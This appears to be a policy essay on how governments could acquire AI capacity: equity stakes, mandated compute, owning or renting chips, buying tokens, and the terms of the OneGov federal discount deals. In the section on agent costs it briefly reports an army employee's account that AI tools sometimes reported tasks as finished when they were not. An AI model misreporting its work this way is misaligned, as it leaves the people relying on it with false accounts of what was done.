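The law scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz have proposed a tax that companies would pay in shares. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, sets out their reasons. The government would not have to spend anything, and the tax would be more accountable than a deal the president made because Congress would pass it. Public pension funds and the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska already own shares in private companies.

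A public fund that held 5 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion would own $50 billion in shares. If it could pay out 4 per cent a year, it would have $2 billion to spend, more than four times the yearly cost of a full NAIRR. Shared equally, that $2 billion would give each American about $6 a year. Equity can pay for public capacity or share profits, but an agency that needed compute would still have to decide what to buy and then buy it.

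The Cato Institute (2026) warns that government could back the wrong companies, as it might have done with Yahoo or MySpace in the early years of the internet. A tax on all the leading companies would reduce that risk, because officials would not have to choose among them. The R Street Institute objects more broadly that decisions would move from entrepreneurs to officials. In October 2025, Cowen called Trump's stakes in other industries "a recipe for disaster".

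Schneier and Sanders (2026), who support public AI, suspect in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that companies would welcome a public shareholder because they expect to gain more from favourable policies than they give up in stock. They prefer a tax on the energy AI uses, together with public AI.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, sees the same conflict of interest and argues that a government can't credibly be a company's shareholder, customer and regulator unless those roles are strictly separated. He would have an independent fund hold the shares, with few or no voting rights, and would rule out bailouts and special treatment in court or in public contracts. Chen, by contrast, calls stakes without control a missed opportunity, and notes that the US government took 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion without a seat on the board.

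They disagree because they want different things from the shares. A government can collect money through a fund without votes, but it needs votes to influence a company. It will then find it harder to punish a company it helps to run. For aims such as safety testing, a law that binds every developer avoids that conflict and also covers companies in which the state owns no shares.

Governments could also require companies to set some compute aside for public use. Kalash would have companies that benefit from public contracts, energy or research money give something in return, such as affordable compute credits for universities and start-ups. He does not propose an amount. One per cent of the compute that the five largest owners held at the end of 2025 would be about 142,000 H100-equivalents, or 28 times the size of NAIRR. Renting that much at $2 per chip per hour would cost $2.5 billion a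 year.

Companies would pass some of the cost of that compute on to customers or build less. They would also have an incentive to provide their oldest chips at the least busy hours, so the rules would have to specify which chips and which hours. A safety institute would still be using machines owned by the companies it tests. A levy of the same value would let the government spend the money on chips, tokens or staff, but legislators may find it easier to demand compute than to pass a new tax.

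### Which objections apply to which purchases

The case against a government data centre is considerably stronger than the case against paying for AI models by the token, except where the concern is who controls the model.

| Objection | Owning computers | Renting computers | Buying tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government can't hire enough experts | Strong, unless a contractor runs them | Moderate | Weak, but someone must judge the product |
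| Budget gaps leave capacity idle | Strong | Applies to reserved capacity | Weak |
| Public money strengthens dominant companies | Applies mainly to chip suppliers | Applies, especially to long commitments | Applies, especially to deals only large companies can afford |
| The supplier controls the model | Does not apply to open models | Does not apply to open models | Strong |
| The state needs fewer people's cooperation | Strongest, as no supplier can object | Strong | Applies, though a supplier's terms may limit it |
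| The public gets no share of AI companies' profits | Applies | Applies | Applies |

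## Whether more money would give public bodies more useful capacity

More money may not buy more capacity, though supporters and critics of public AI purchases mostly assume it would. A public body can be short of something other than compute, such as skilled staff or permission to use a model. And when chips are scarce, a government that buys them may only be taking them from somebody else.

Safety institutes and some university groups could probably make good use of more compute now, while most agencies have other problems to fix first. Large purchases in 2026 probably took most of their capacity from other buyers, but that share should fall as suppliers have more time to add supply.

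### Asking what researchers need

In August 2022 the British government was reviewing the country's future need for computing. In *Future of Compute Review*, a submission from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, Heim and Anderljung (2022) urged the government to ask how best to support academic AI research, not only whether Britain should provide academics with compute.

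Governments could instead give researchers money and let them choose between chips, staff and data. Heim and Anderljung thought researchers might well choose better than a central planner. They also listed possible reasons to provide compute directly: university purchasing rules can make compute hard to buy, a national buyer can negotiate lower prices, and academics may prefer theory to building large systems.

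The last of these is a reason for public compute only if the government wants more large-scale experiments than academics do. Lower prices are a better reason, but only for money researchers would have spent on compute anyway. If a national buyer gets a 30 per cent discount, $100,000 buys compute with a list price of about $143,000, which helps a team that needs chips but is a poor use of the money if the team needs a programmer.

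A funder could test this cheaply by offering successful applicants a choice between compute and the money it costs to provide. If most chose compute, that would be strong evidence that they were short of it. The funder would know it had been buying the wrong thing if most took the money and used it to hire people.

GovAI also suggested that any British compute fund should host trained models that outsiders could query and study. It suggested stricter review of the risks for users who wanted more compute.

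### Universities

Many academics have very little compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Four H100 GPUs would take about 150 days to train a 13-billion-parameter model once. Many academics have slower chips, and four A100s, the previous generation, would take well over a year.

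Published research also tends to use few chips. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, along with a survey of 229 lead authors. The median paper used four GPUs, and the median project in the survey took 123 days. Only 13 per cent of the papers were about training models from scratch. Most studied how finished models behave or adapted them to new tasks.

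This pattern could mean that four GPUs are enough for most good questions, or that academics have learnt to ask only questions they can answer with four GPUs. Published papers can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include the experiments that nobody could afford to run.

Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs a team used and how often others cited its work. The correlation was stronger when they measured total processing speed, which reflects the quality of the chips as well as their number. Neither result shows that compute caused the citations, since famous laboratories attract both chips and readers. The data are also incomplete. Only about one paper in six disclosed how many GPUs it used, and 46 per cent of the authors whose answers could be checked against their papers had used more than the paper said. *More Computational Resources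 Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers on language processing, reaches the conclusion in its title. That is a reason not to expect a breakthrough from every extra chip, but a field-wide average is weak evidence about the few teams whose experiments need a thousand chips.

Two figures would show more directly whether academics lack compute: how many chip-hours researchers request compared with how many are available, and how much of the time the chips are busy. NAIRR's count of about 900 supported teams and educators gives neither. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers AI access, including NAIRR, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results.

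Requests are weaker evidence than high utilisation, because people who apply for free chip time have a reason to ask for more than they need. High utilisation matters because waiting times rise steeply as a machine gets busier. In the simplest model of a queue, a machine runs one job at a time and jobs arrive at random. If the machine is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average length of a job. The average wait is therefore four job lengths at 80 per cent utilisation and nineteen at 95 per cent.

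Making the second machine 10 per cent faster would cut that wait from nineteen job lengths to about six. A modest purchase can therefore help a lot when existing machines are nearly full. If they are half empty, the money would do more good spent on support staff or on telling people about the machines.

Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the American universities that do the most research made up about 71 per cent of users of national computing resources and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* Smaller universities may have needed less computing time, or they may have lacked the staff to apply for it and run large jobs, a shortage that more chips would not fix. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of scientists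 who wanted more computing, but also better data archives, software, training and posts for people who know both AI and a science. These needs were deliberately not ranked.

Even researchers who win access may be unable to use it. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, calls the gap between winning an award and being permitted to use it the "authorization gap". She found only three conditions hidden in the rules of the ten programmes she examined, though she had expected many. The rules were much vaguer about what happened after an award. Six programmes did not state how long access lasted, and at least eight did not make clear whether winners could start work without further approval from their universities.

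Lavinda also followed one award of her own, a 25-seat AI workspace for a research team at an unnamed American university. The university required a review even of free AI tools. She asked for permission to use the workspace with public data, got an automatic ticket number, and had heard nothing more after 18 days. This is one case, and the wait was not very long, but a two-month review would use up a sixth of a twelve-month award, whatever its size.

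Extra public compute would therefore be most useful to university groups that have the skills and permission to run large experiments and are waiting for chips. Such groups certainly exist, though nobody has counted them. Lavinda wants programmes to publish the share of awards that people use, how long they take to start and whether they keep going. Those figures would cost very little to collect.

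### Ordinary agencies

Agencies' experience with Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 shows that more money does not always add useful capacity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in late April that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and start using its newest models. Six weeks later, agency technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Although the NSA is one of the agencies best able to use such a model, a bigger budget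 would not have helped it keep access.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that an agency negotiating a contract can end up setting policy for the whole administration. Other agencies then look for exceptions. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) describes other agencies testing Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court.

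For office work, tokens are too cheap for their cost to be the main obstacle. More likely obstacles are a lack of approved tools, old data systems and too little training. There is little evidence on how much each of these matters, and agencies could gather more by recording why each proposed use of AI stalled.

Programming is different. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. If 10,000 government programmers used that much on 250 working days a year, the annual bill would be $750 million, slightly more than a generous estimate of what the whole federal government now spends on tokens. The army used up its token pool in weeks, which suggests that some parts of government are already near this level of use. Money will matter more to agencies as their staff move from chatbots to agents, provided the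 agents pass security approval.

### Safety institutes

Safety institutes have the best case that money limits their work, especially experiments that retrain models, which need far more chips than evaluations do.

High chip rents have made such experiments harder to afford. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives a market rate of $6.53 an hour in late November for Nvidia's H200, which has about the same processing speed as an H100 and more memory. At that rate, one H200 would cost about $57,000 a year and a standing reserve of 1,000 would cost about $57 million, compared with $17.5 million at $2 an hour.

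IFP proposed giving CAISI, the American institute, $84 million a year and 184 staff. If each person cost $250,000 a year including overheads, staff would cost $46 million. The other $38 million would rent about 660 H200s, or between three and four per person, with nothing left for tokens. The institute would then have about as few chips per person as the typical academic in the 2024 survey.

An institute with another $10 million a year could hire 40 people or rent about 175 chips, enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model roughly a hundred times a year. The chips would probably help a team with good experiments waiting more than a few additional colleagues would, but they would be of very little use to an institute that can't recruit anyone to design the experiments.

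AI research agents would make chips a bigger constraint relative to people. An institute could find out what it lacks most by listing the experiments it has approved but not run, and noting whether each is waiting for chips, people or access to a model. AISI is well placed to publish such a list because it allocates its own share of Britain's public AI compute.

### How much of a purchase is new capacity

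Even a buyer that needs chips may add nothing to the world's supply. Economists' standard method uses two elasticities to estimate how much of a purchase comes from extra production and how much from other buyers buying less. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which other buyers reduce their purchases for the same price rise.

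Let *Q* be the amount in the market and *D* the government's extra purchase. The price has to rise until new supply and other buyers' cuts together cover *D*. If the price rises by a small fraction *x*, sellers add *Q* · *s* · *x* and other buyers give up *Q* · *d* · *x*, so:

*D* = *Q* · *x* · (*s* + *d*)

The price therefore rises by *x* = *D* / (*Q* · (*s* + *d*)), and the part of the purchase that becomes new supply is:

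*D* · *s* / (*s* + *d*)

Suppose a government buys 100,000 H100-equivalents, about twenty times the size of NAIRR, when the world has 20 million. If supply is fixed, the price elasticity of supply (*s*) is 0, and every chip comes from another user. If *s* and the price elasticity of demand (*d*) are both 1 in magnitude, half the chips are new and the other half come from other users.

| Supply elasticity (*s*) | Demand elasticity (*d*) | New supply | Taken from other buyers | Rise in price |
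|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 17,000 | 83,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67,000 | 33,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 75,000 | 25,000 | 0.1% |

Some evidence about *d* comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which gives a preliminary estimate that the short-run elasticity of demand for the use of language models is just above 1. That estimate is for tokens, while the example is about chips, and the two prices can move in opposite directions. According to Parekh, rents for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 48 per cent between late August and late November 2026, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent. Chips are also only part of the cost of a token. If a 10 per cent rise in rents raised token prices by 5 per cent, demand for chips would fall by about 5 per cent, and *d* would be about 0.5.

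The value of *s* depends mostly on how long suppliers have to respond. Within a few months supply is almost fixed, because data centres can install only the chips that factories have already made. Over two or three years, chip designers can order more, factories can expand and data-centre builders can find more electricity. A reasonable guess is that *s* is between 0 and 0.2 over six months and between 1 and 3 over several years. If *d* is 1, then at most a sixth of a sudden purchase would be new capacity, and between a half and three-quarters of a purchase that suppliers had known about for years.

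The formula treats all 20 million H100-equivalents as one market, although owners keep many of them for their own use and have rented out others on long contracts. If only a million were available to rent, the same purchase would be a tenth of the market. With fixed supply and *d* at 1, rents would rise by roughly 10 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent.

### The shortage in early 2026

The supply of AI compute appeared close to fixed in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at busy times, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* For most of the year there was hardly any market for rentals of less than three years. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that almost all new chips went into contracts of up to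 five years, because large AI laboratories and cloud companies could raise money more easily than other buyers (凤凰网, 2026, *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？*). A university that wanted a thousand chips for a year would have had trouble finding them at a reasonable price.

Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's capacity for inference was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. It calculated that if all of Nvidia's newest chips had run one large open model at the end of 2025, they could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests that coding agents often send. Its estimates of possible demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

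These ranges are too wide to prove a general shortage. If capacity was five times demand at the end of 2025, and both kept growing at those rates, demand would catch up in about eighteen months. For long requests, it may already have caught up. Epoch AI also expects people to switch to smaller models when the largest become expensive, so a shortage of the best models needn't leave everyone without AI.

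### The dispute over access to Mythos

In April 2026 the US government reportedly tried to protect its own share of a scarce model by keeping new users out. Around 50 organisations, including the NSA, then had access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model for finding software flaws, and Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the White House objected, and an administration official confirmed it to Bloomberg that night (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

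The official did not confirm the reason. The Journal's unnamed sources said officials feared that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more customers without affecting the government's use. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was among those who thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed deals for more capacity, but it would take time to arrive. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* lists security as another concern, which is plausible because the model can break into software.

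Anthropic told Axios that "compute is not a constraint". It has an obvious interest in telling customers so, and officials who disliked the plan for security reasons had some interest in giving a less alarming reason. The episode is therefore good evidence that the government opposed wider access, but weaker evidence that capacity was short. Records of how often Mythos users hit a limit that month would show whether it was.

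If capacity really was full, having 120 equally heavy users instead of 50 would have left each with 42 per cent as much capacity. Anthropic was also choosing users from a list rather than allocating access by price. More public money could have moved an agency up the queue but could not have added capacity to run Mythos within weeks.

Keeping companies out also has a downside for the government. Some of the 70 would presumably have used Mythos to repair software that public bodies run, so an agency that protects its own access may have to find more flaws itself.

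### Falling rents and the buyers who give way

By late November, rental contracts for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips were 10 per cent cheaper than in October, which SemiAnalysis called the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract. SpaceX, which now runs the Colossus data centres, cut its rates for small clusters of recent Nvidia chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, Parekh reports. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Brokers said some start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they did not need (The Information, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

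JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. A government order for 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 44,000 B200s, or 0.3 per cent of the chips shipped in 2026. Manufacturers can clearly expand output a great deal over two years, but that doesn't show how much one more order would add to supply, since they may already be building as fast as they can.

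New American export rules also freed about 300 megawatts of capacity that overseas customers had been renting. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at around $5 per chip per hour. A government could rent all of them for about $2.2 billion a year. That would take far less capacity from other users than it would have in the spring, when buyers were competing for the same few chips.

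The easing has not reached every kind of machine. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that clusters of up to roughly 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some large, tightly connected ones were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, 2026, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*). He rents out both, so he has a reason to make demand sound strong, but the difference is plausible because training a very large model needs thousands of chips with fast links between them. Most university projects and safety experiments would fit on the smaller clusters.

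If a public purchase displaces other buyers, they are unlikely to be the largest AI companies. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that small developers cut back most when prices rise, while companies that have built AI into their products keep paying. It offers no measurements, but the argument makes sense. Epoch AI estimates that leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so there are many other users who could be displaced. Some are university groups that rent chips themselves, so a national research programme that bought compute in a hurry could raise prices for the people it was meant to help.

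Buying tokens may affect the large developers more. Musk said in early December that he wanted to rent outside chips for inference on SpaceX's model, Grok, so that SpaceX could use all the capacity it had not rented out at Colossus 2 for training. A developer that has to serve a big new government customer may instead move chips from training its next model to inference. People who want AI development to slow down would see that as a benefit.

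Displacement can benefit the public even though it doesn't add to the world's supply of chips, for example if a safety institute finds a dangerous flaw using a chip that would otherwise have generated advertisements. But supporters can't count the whole 100,000 as additional capacity, because they have to subtract the value of whatever the other buyers gave up.

Public bodies can also avoid some displacement by running their work when demand is low. Anthropic has encouraged customers to use its models outside busy hours, when some chips would otherwise be idle. A ministry with 200,000 case notes to process can easily wait until night to run the job.

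Suppliers' records would be a better guide than prices to how much capacity a public purchase adds. An order of 100,000 H100-equivalents would move the world price by at most about 0.5 per cent on the assumptions in the table, which is too little to detect in a market where prices fell 10 per cent in a month. A government could instead require a seller to disclose whether it ordered extra chips to fill the contract, when they arrived and which customers it turned away in the meantime. The value of *d* is currently a guess, but it could be estimated from the chips released by the export rules, because they came onto the market for reasons unrelated to demand. Researchers would need to find out how far rents fell and how much more other customers rented as a result.

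## Whether to own, rent or buy by the token

Buying tokens suits most government office work, because agencies use AI lightly and unevenly and their staff want the best models. Research that examines or retrains a model needs owned or rented chips. At late-2026 prices, owning chips costs much less than renting them if the chips are kept busy, but rents change so quickly that this may no longer be true by the time a new machine opens.

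### What each route provides

| | Owning chips | Renting chips | Buying tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per hour if the chips are busy | Follows the market | Lowest for light or irregular use |
| Time to start | Often years | Days to months, depending on supply | Days, once the agency has approved the model |
| Secrecy | Strongest | Depends on the cloud company's security | Depends on the supplier's security |
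| Frontier models | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | Yes |
| Freedom to study a model's internals | Full, for open models | Full, for open models | Little or none |
| Main dependence | Chip supplier | Cloud company | Model company and its cloud |

Buying by the token is the quickest option, though an agency's approval process can take far longer than the purchase. Bracken reports that Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argues that GSA's shared platform, USAi, saves other agencies months of security approval and lengthy trials. Palmer has an interest in promoting USAi, but he is right that a long trial is of little use if the company has replaced the model by the time the trial ends.

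Secrecy is a weaker reason to own machines than it used to be. The Pentagon launched a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). Suppliers have also installed commercial models on classified networks. Ownership still gives the most protection to material that no outside company may handle.

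### What an owned chip costs

An owner pays for a chip whether or not anyone uses it, so the cost of an hour's work depends on how much of the time the chip is busy:

cost per useful chip-hour = (purchase price ÷ years of life + yearly running cost) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

Raffel puts the price of an Nvidia B200, including the rest of the system, at about C$100,000, or C$20,000 a year over five years. The cost per useful hour depends on utilisation, the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the chip does useful work. At 80 per cent utilisation the chip works 7,008 hours a year, so each useful hour costs C$2.85 before running costs, compared with C$5.71 at 40 per cent.

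The table below also assumes C$5,000 a year per chip for electricity, staff and repairs, and an exchange rate of 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar.

| Years of life | Utilisation | Before running costs | With running costs | With running costs, in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | C$2.85 | C$3.57 | $2.57 |
| 5 | 40% | C$5.71 | C$7.13 | $5.14 |
| 3 | 80% | C$4.76 | C$5.47 | $3.94 |
| 3 | 40% | C$9.51 | C$10.94 | $7.88 |

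Chips rarely stop working after three years, but newer ones may do the same work for much less money. Each chip in Summit, an American supercomputer that opened in 2018, does about an eighth as much AI work as an H100, which Nvidia introduced four years later. An owner can keep using old chips for small jobs, so the three-year figures are a cautious estimate.

In late November 2026 SpaceX was charging $10 to $12 an hour for recent Nvidia chips in small clusters. All four results in the table are below that range. At a rent of $10 an hour, owning a chip that lasts five years is cheaper than renting if the chip is busy more than about 21 per cent of the time. If it lasts three years, the break-even point is about 32 per cent.

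But the comparison is sensitive to rents. If they fell to $5, the break-even points would double, to 41 and 63 per cent. At $2, which many buyers would have considered normal not long ago, an owned chip would cost more than a rented one even if it ran constantly for five years. Rents rose and fell sharply in autumn 2026. Whether owning saves money depends partly on average rents over several years, which nobody can forecast well.

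The formula also omits some costs. A government that borrows the purchase price at 4 per cent and repays it evenly would pay roughly C$2,000 a year in interest per chip, and it might also need a new building or power line. A renter pays for these costs through the hourly price.

High utilisation also makes users wait. In the simple queue described earlier, the wait is about four job lengths at 80 per cent utilisation. Researchers can often accept that, but an official who wants a letter summarised can't. If an agency used its chips only during a 40-hour office week, they would be busy 24 per cent of the time and cost about C$12 per hour of use over a five-year life.

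### Which work suits which route

**Bulk office work** is the clearest case for buying by the token. A server with eight B200s would cost about $144,000 a year on the five-year assumptions above. A thousand officials who each make ten requests a day, such as summarizing a 6,000-word document, would use $115,000 of tokens a year at Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price, or $69,000 with the new federal discount. They would also probably get a much stronger model than they could run on one server. A very large agency might eventually save money by running an open model for routine requests, but it would need engineers to maintain it and enough work to keep the chips busy at night.

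For confidential work, the choice depends on where the rules allow the data to go. A ministry with 200,000 sets of case notes could have a commercial model read them for about $1,200, if it has approved that model for personal data. If the rules bar sending the notes to a model company but allow a secure cloud, renting eight chips for a week at $10 per chip per hour would cost about $13,400. Buying the server for this one job would cost more than ten times as much as renting. A ministry should therefore find out what its secrecy rules forbid before it orders a machine. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have more reason to own chips because they have secret work all year.

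Safety research needs tokens for evaluations and chips for retraining models or studying their internals. Training a 13-billion-parameter model once takes roughly 6,300 B200-hours. That costs about $16,000 on owned chips that are busy 80 per cent of the time, and $63,000 on chips rented at $10 an hour. An institute that runs such experiments all year would save a lot by owning chips or having a guaranteed share of a public machine, but one that runs them twice a year should rent.

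**Open science** is also a reason to own or rent chips rather than buy tokens, because other researchers must be able to repeat the work, and a university can keep a copy of an open model for as long as it likes. Shared public machines suit this work well if enough researchers want them.

A research programme can own chips for its steady needs and rent more for busy periods. Suppose it needs 1,000 chips for ten months of the year and 3,000 for the other two. At $18,000 a year per owned chip and $10 an hour for rented ones, owning all 3,000 would cost $54 million a year and renting everything would cost $117 million. Owning 1,000 and renting the other 2,000 for two months would cost $47 million. That is only 13 per cent less than owning everything, but the saving would be 40 per cent if rented chips cost $5 an hour. Mixing the two works only if the extra chips are available when the programme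 needs them.

### The federal discount agreements

The US government's OneGov programme, in which GSA negotiates software prices for all federal agencies, is the largest public experiment in buying AI models rather than machines. It began with offers that cost agencies almost nothing.

On 6 August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to each federal agency for $1 for a year. Anthropic followed on 12 August with a $1 offer for all three branches of government, and Google on 21 August with Gemini for 47 cents (Token Runner, *A Dollar a Year*, 2026). Other companies joined later, and by spring 2026 GSA's *OneGov IT* page listed xAI's Grok at 42 cents per organisation, Perplexity's search tool at 25 cents per agency and Microsoft's Copilot free for the first year.

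GSA announced a ChatGPT price of $1 per agency, but its page listed $1 per user. An agency with 10,000 employees would pay $1 under the first description and $10,000 under the second. Both sums are tiny compared with the normal price.

Agencies took up the offers quickly. In May 2026 a GSA official said they had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*). GSA later put the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of roughly 3.5 million employees. It has not explained how it calculated the savings. If it counted the full list price of every licence, much of the $1.4 billion is money that agencies would not have spent.

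The companies had an obvious reason to sell so cheaply. In *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government*, Shadid compares the offers with earlier strategies at Palantir and SpaceX, which used cheap pilot projects to win long and profitable federal contracts.

The three main offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI announced its new terms on 10 September, and they took effect on 1 October. Agencies get 50 per cent off ChatGPT tokens until 31 December 2028, with no minimum order or spending commitment. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported that state, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. That brings the number of eligible public employees to about 23 million.

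OpenAI also waived its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). For many agencies the waiver could be worth more than the token discount. An agency with 10,000 users would save $1.8 million a year in licence fees. If each user makes ten requests a day and ChatGPT costs about as much per request as Claude, half-price tokens would save the agency another $575,000.

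OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* limits the discount to "eligible first-party usage", so an agency should check whether tokens it buys inside a contractor's software qualify. Each agency also has to place and pay for its own order. Verified government bodies pay half price for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's cyber-defence model for them, but the standard commercial price for Daybreak Red, which supports more advanced work such as testing whether attackers could exploit a flaw.

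Anthropic first extended its old offer to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On 27 October GSA announced a replacement offer, which gives agencies 40 per cent off Claude tokens, again with no minimum purchase. Google extended its 47-cent offer to 15 November, and GSA still listed that price later that month.

A 50 per cent discount may not be a better deal than a 40 per cent one, because companies have different list prices and their models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. An agency can find out which is cheaper by running both models on a few hundred of its own documents and comparing the total bills and the quality of the answers.

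### How agents change the bill

If staff use a model twice as much as expected, an agency on a flat fee pays the same and the company bears the extra cost, whereas an agency paying by the token bears it itself. US agencies can't legally spend more than Congress has given them, so one that runs out of money for tokens has to limit use or find savings elsewhere, as the army had to when its supposedly unlimited pool ran out.

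Token pricing is still a good deal for light users. People on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform sent about two prompts a week in its first months. At 4.6 cents a prompt, that comes to less than $5 a year per person, while a $15 monthly seat would have cost $180.

The main threat to budgets is agents, which carry out a task in many steps. An agent fixing a software bug may read dozens of files, write a change, run a test, read the error message and try again. At each step it processes much of the earlier material again, and the customer pays for all these tokens even when the agent fails. Weisberger reports that, according to one army employee, the tools sometimes reported work as finished when it was not.

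*Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) reports an October 2026 McKinsey estimate that agents use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as basic chatbot queries. *Agentic AI Tokenomics* (Perez) cites a lower range of four to 15 times from the research firm Signal65. Perez works for Dell, which sells servers to agencies that want to run their own models, so he has a reason to stress the cost of tokens. The two ranges overlap, but both are too wide for an agency to budget around.

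An agency whose 10,000 employees each make ten requests a day, 250 days a year, would make 25 million requests a year, which would cost $1.15 million at Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price. Suppose AI agents then take over a fifth of those tasks.

| Arrangement | Yearly bill |
|---|---|
| Flat fee of $1 per agency | $1 |
| Tokens at 40% off, chatbot only | $690,000 |
| A fifth of tasks use 5 times as many tokens | $1.24 million |
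| A fifth of tasks use 30 times as many tokens | $4.69 million |

The last figure may be too high, because the 6,000-word summary already uses more tokens than a basic query. It could also be too low, if agents made new kinds of work possible and staff gave them more tasks. Even $4.69 million is only $469 per employee, which is small next to a salary. A budget officer would find it harder to predict the bill, which could be anywhere between $690,000 and $4.69 million depending on how staff choose to work.

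A few people can account for most of the cost. Suppose the agency also has 200 programmers who each use $300 of tokens a day at list price, the upper limit that Apple reportedly allows some engineers. They would add $9 million a year after the discount, 13 times the whole agency's chatbot bill. Wilkinson quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who also warns about small groups of power users. Gartner, another research firm, complains that suppliers do not explain clearly how they count and charge for tokens.

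McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that 93 per cent of respondents to a McKinsey survey said they had exceeded their AI budgets. In another survey, a fifth of respondents said operating costs had led their organisations to restrict the use of AI. These figures describe organisations in general, not public agencies, but agencies have less freedom to move money when a bill is too high.

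Falling prices offset some of the growth in use. Blake cites McKinsey's estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen about tenfold a year. If an agent uses 30 times as many tokens and each token costs a tenth as much, the task costs three times as much as before. But agencies get the full saving only if they keep using a model no more capable than the old one, and many will want a better one.

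McKinsey recommends that agencies plan for unsubsidized prices and set hard spending limits. A limit for each office is better than a single agency-wide limit, which one team could use up. Limits on individual agents would help too. An agent that reads five million tokens and writes half a million each day costs about $9 a day after Anthropic's discount. If staff forgot to turn off a hundred of them, the agency would waste almost $330,000 a year.

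A larger bill may still be worth paying. OpenAI says its tools helped Georgia's revenue department cut the time to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. OpenAI chose the example and has products to sell, but if the figures are right, even a few hundred dollars of tokens per form would be cheap. An agency can judge this only if it records what each group of tasks costs with AI and what it would have cost without it.

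### Contract terms that matter

A token contract covers more than price. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists several terms that GSA's announcement left out, including a review after one year. The table compares what an agency would want with what GSA and OpenAI have announced.

| Term | What an agency would want | What OpenAI's federal agreement offers |
|---|---|---|
| Price protection | A maximum price per token for each model | 50% off until the end of 2028, plus most-favoured pricing |
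| Usage data | Tokens and cost by office, user and type of task | Usage and savings data for GSA, plus spending controls |
| Portability | Export of chats, saved projects and instructions in a standard format | None announced |
| Data use | No training on prompts, replies or documents | No training on business data in ChatGPT Enterprise |
| Reserved capacity | A guaranteed amount of use when demand is high | None announced |
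| Exit | Freedom to leave, and notice before a model closes | No minimum order or spending commitment |

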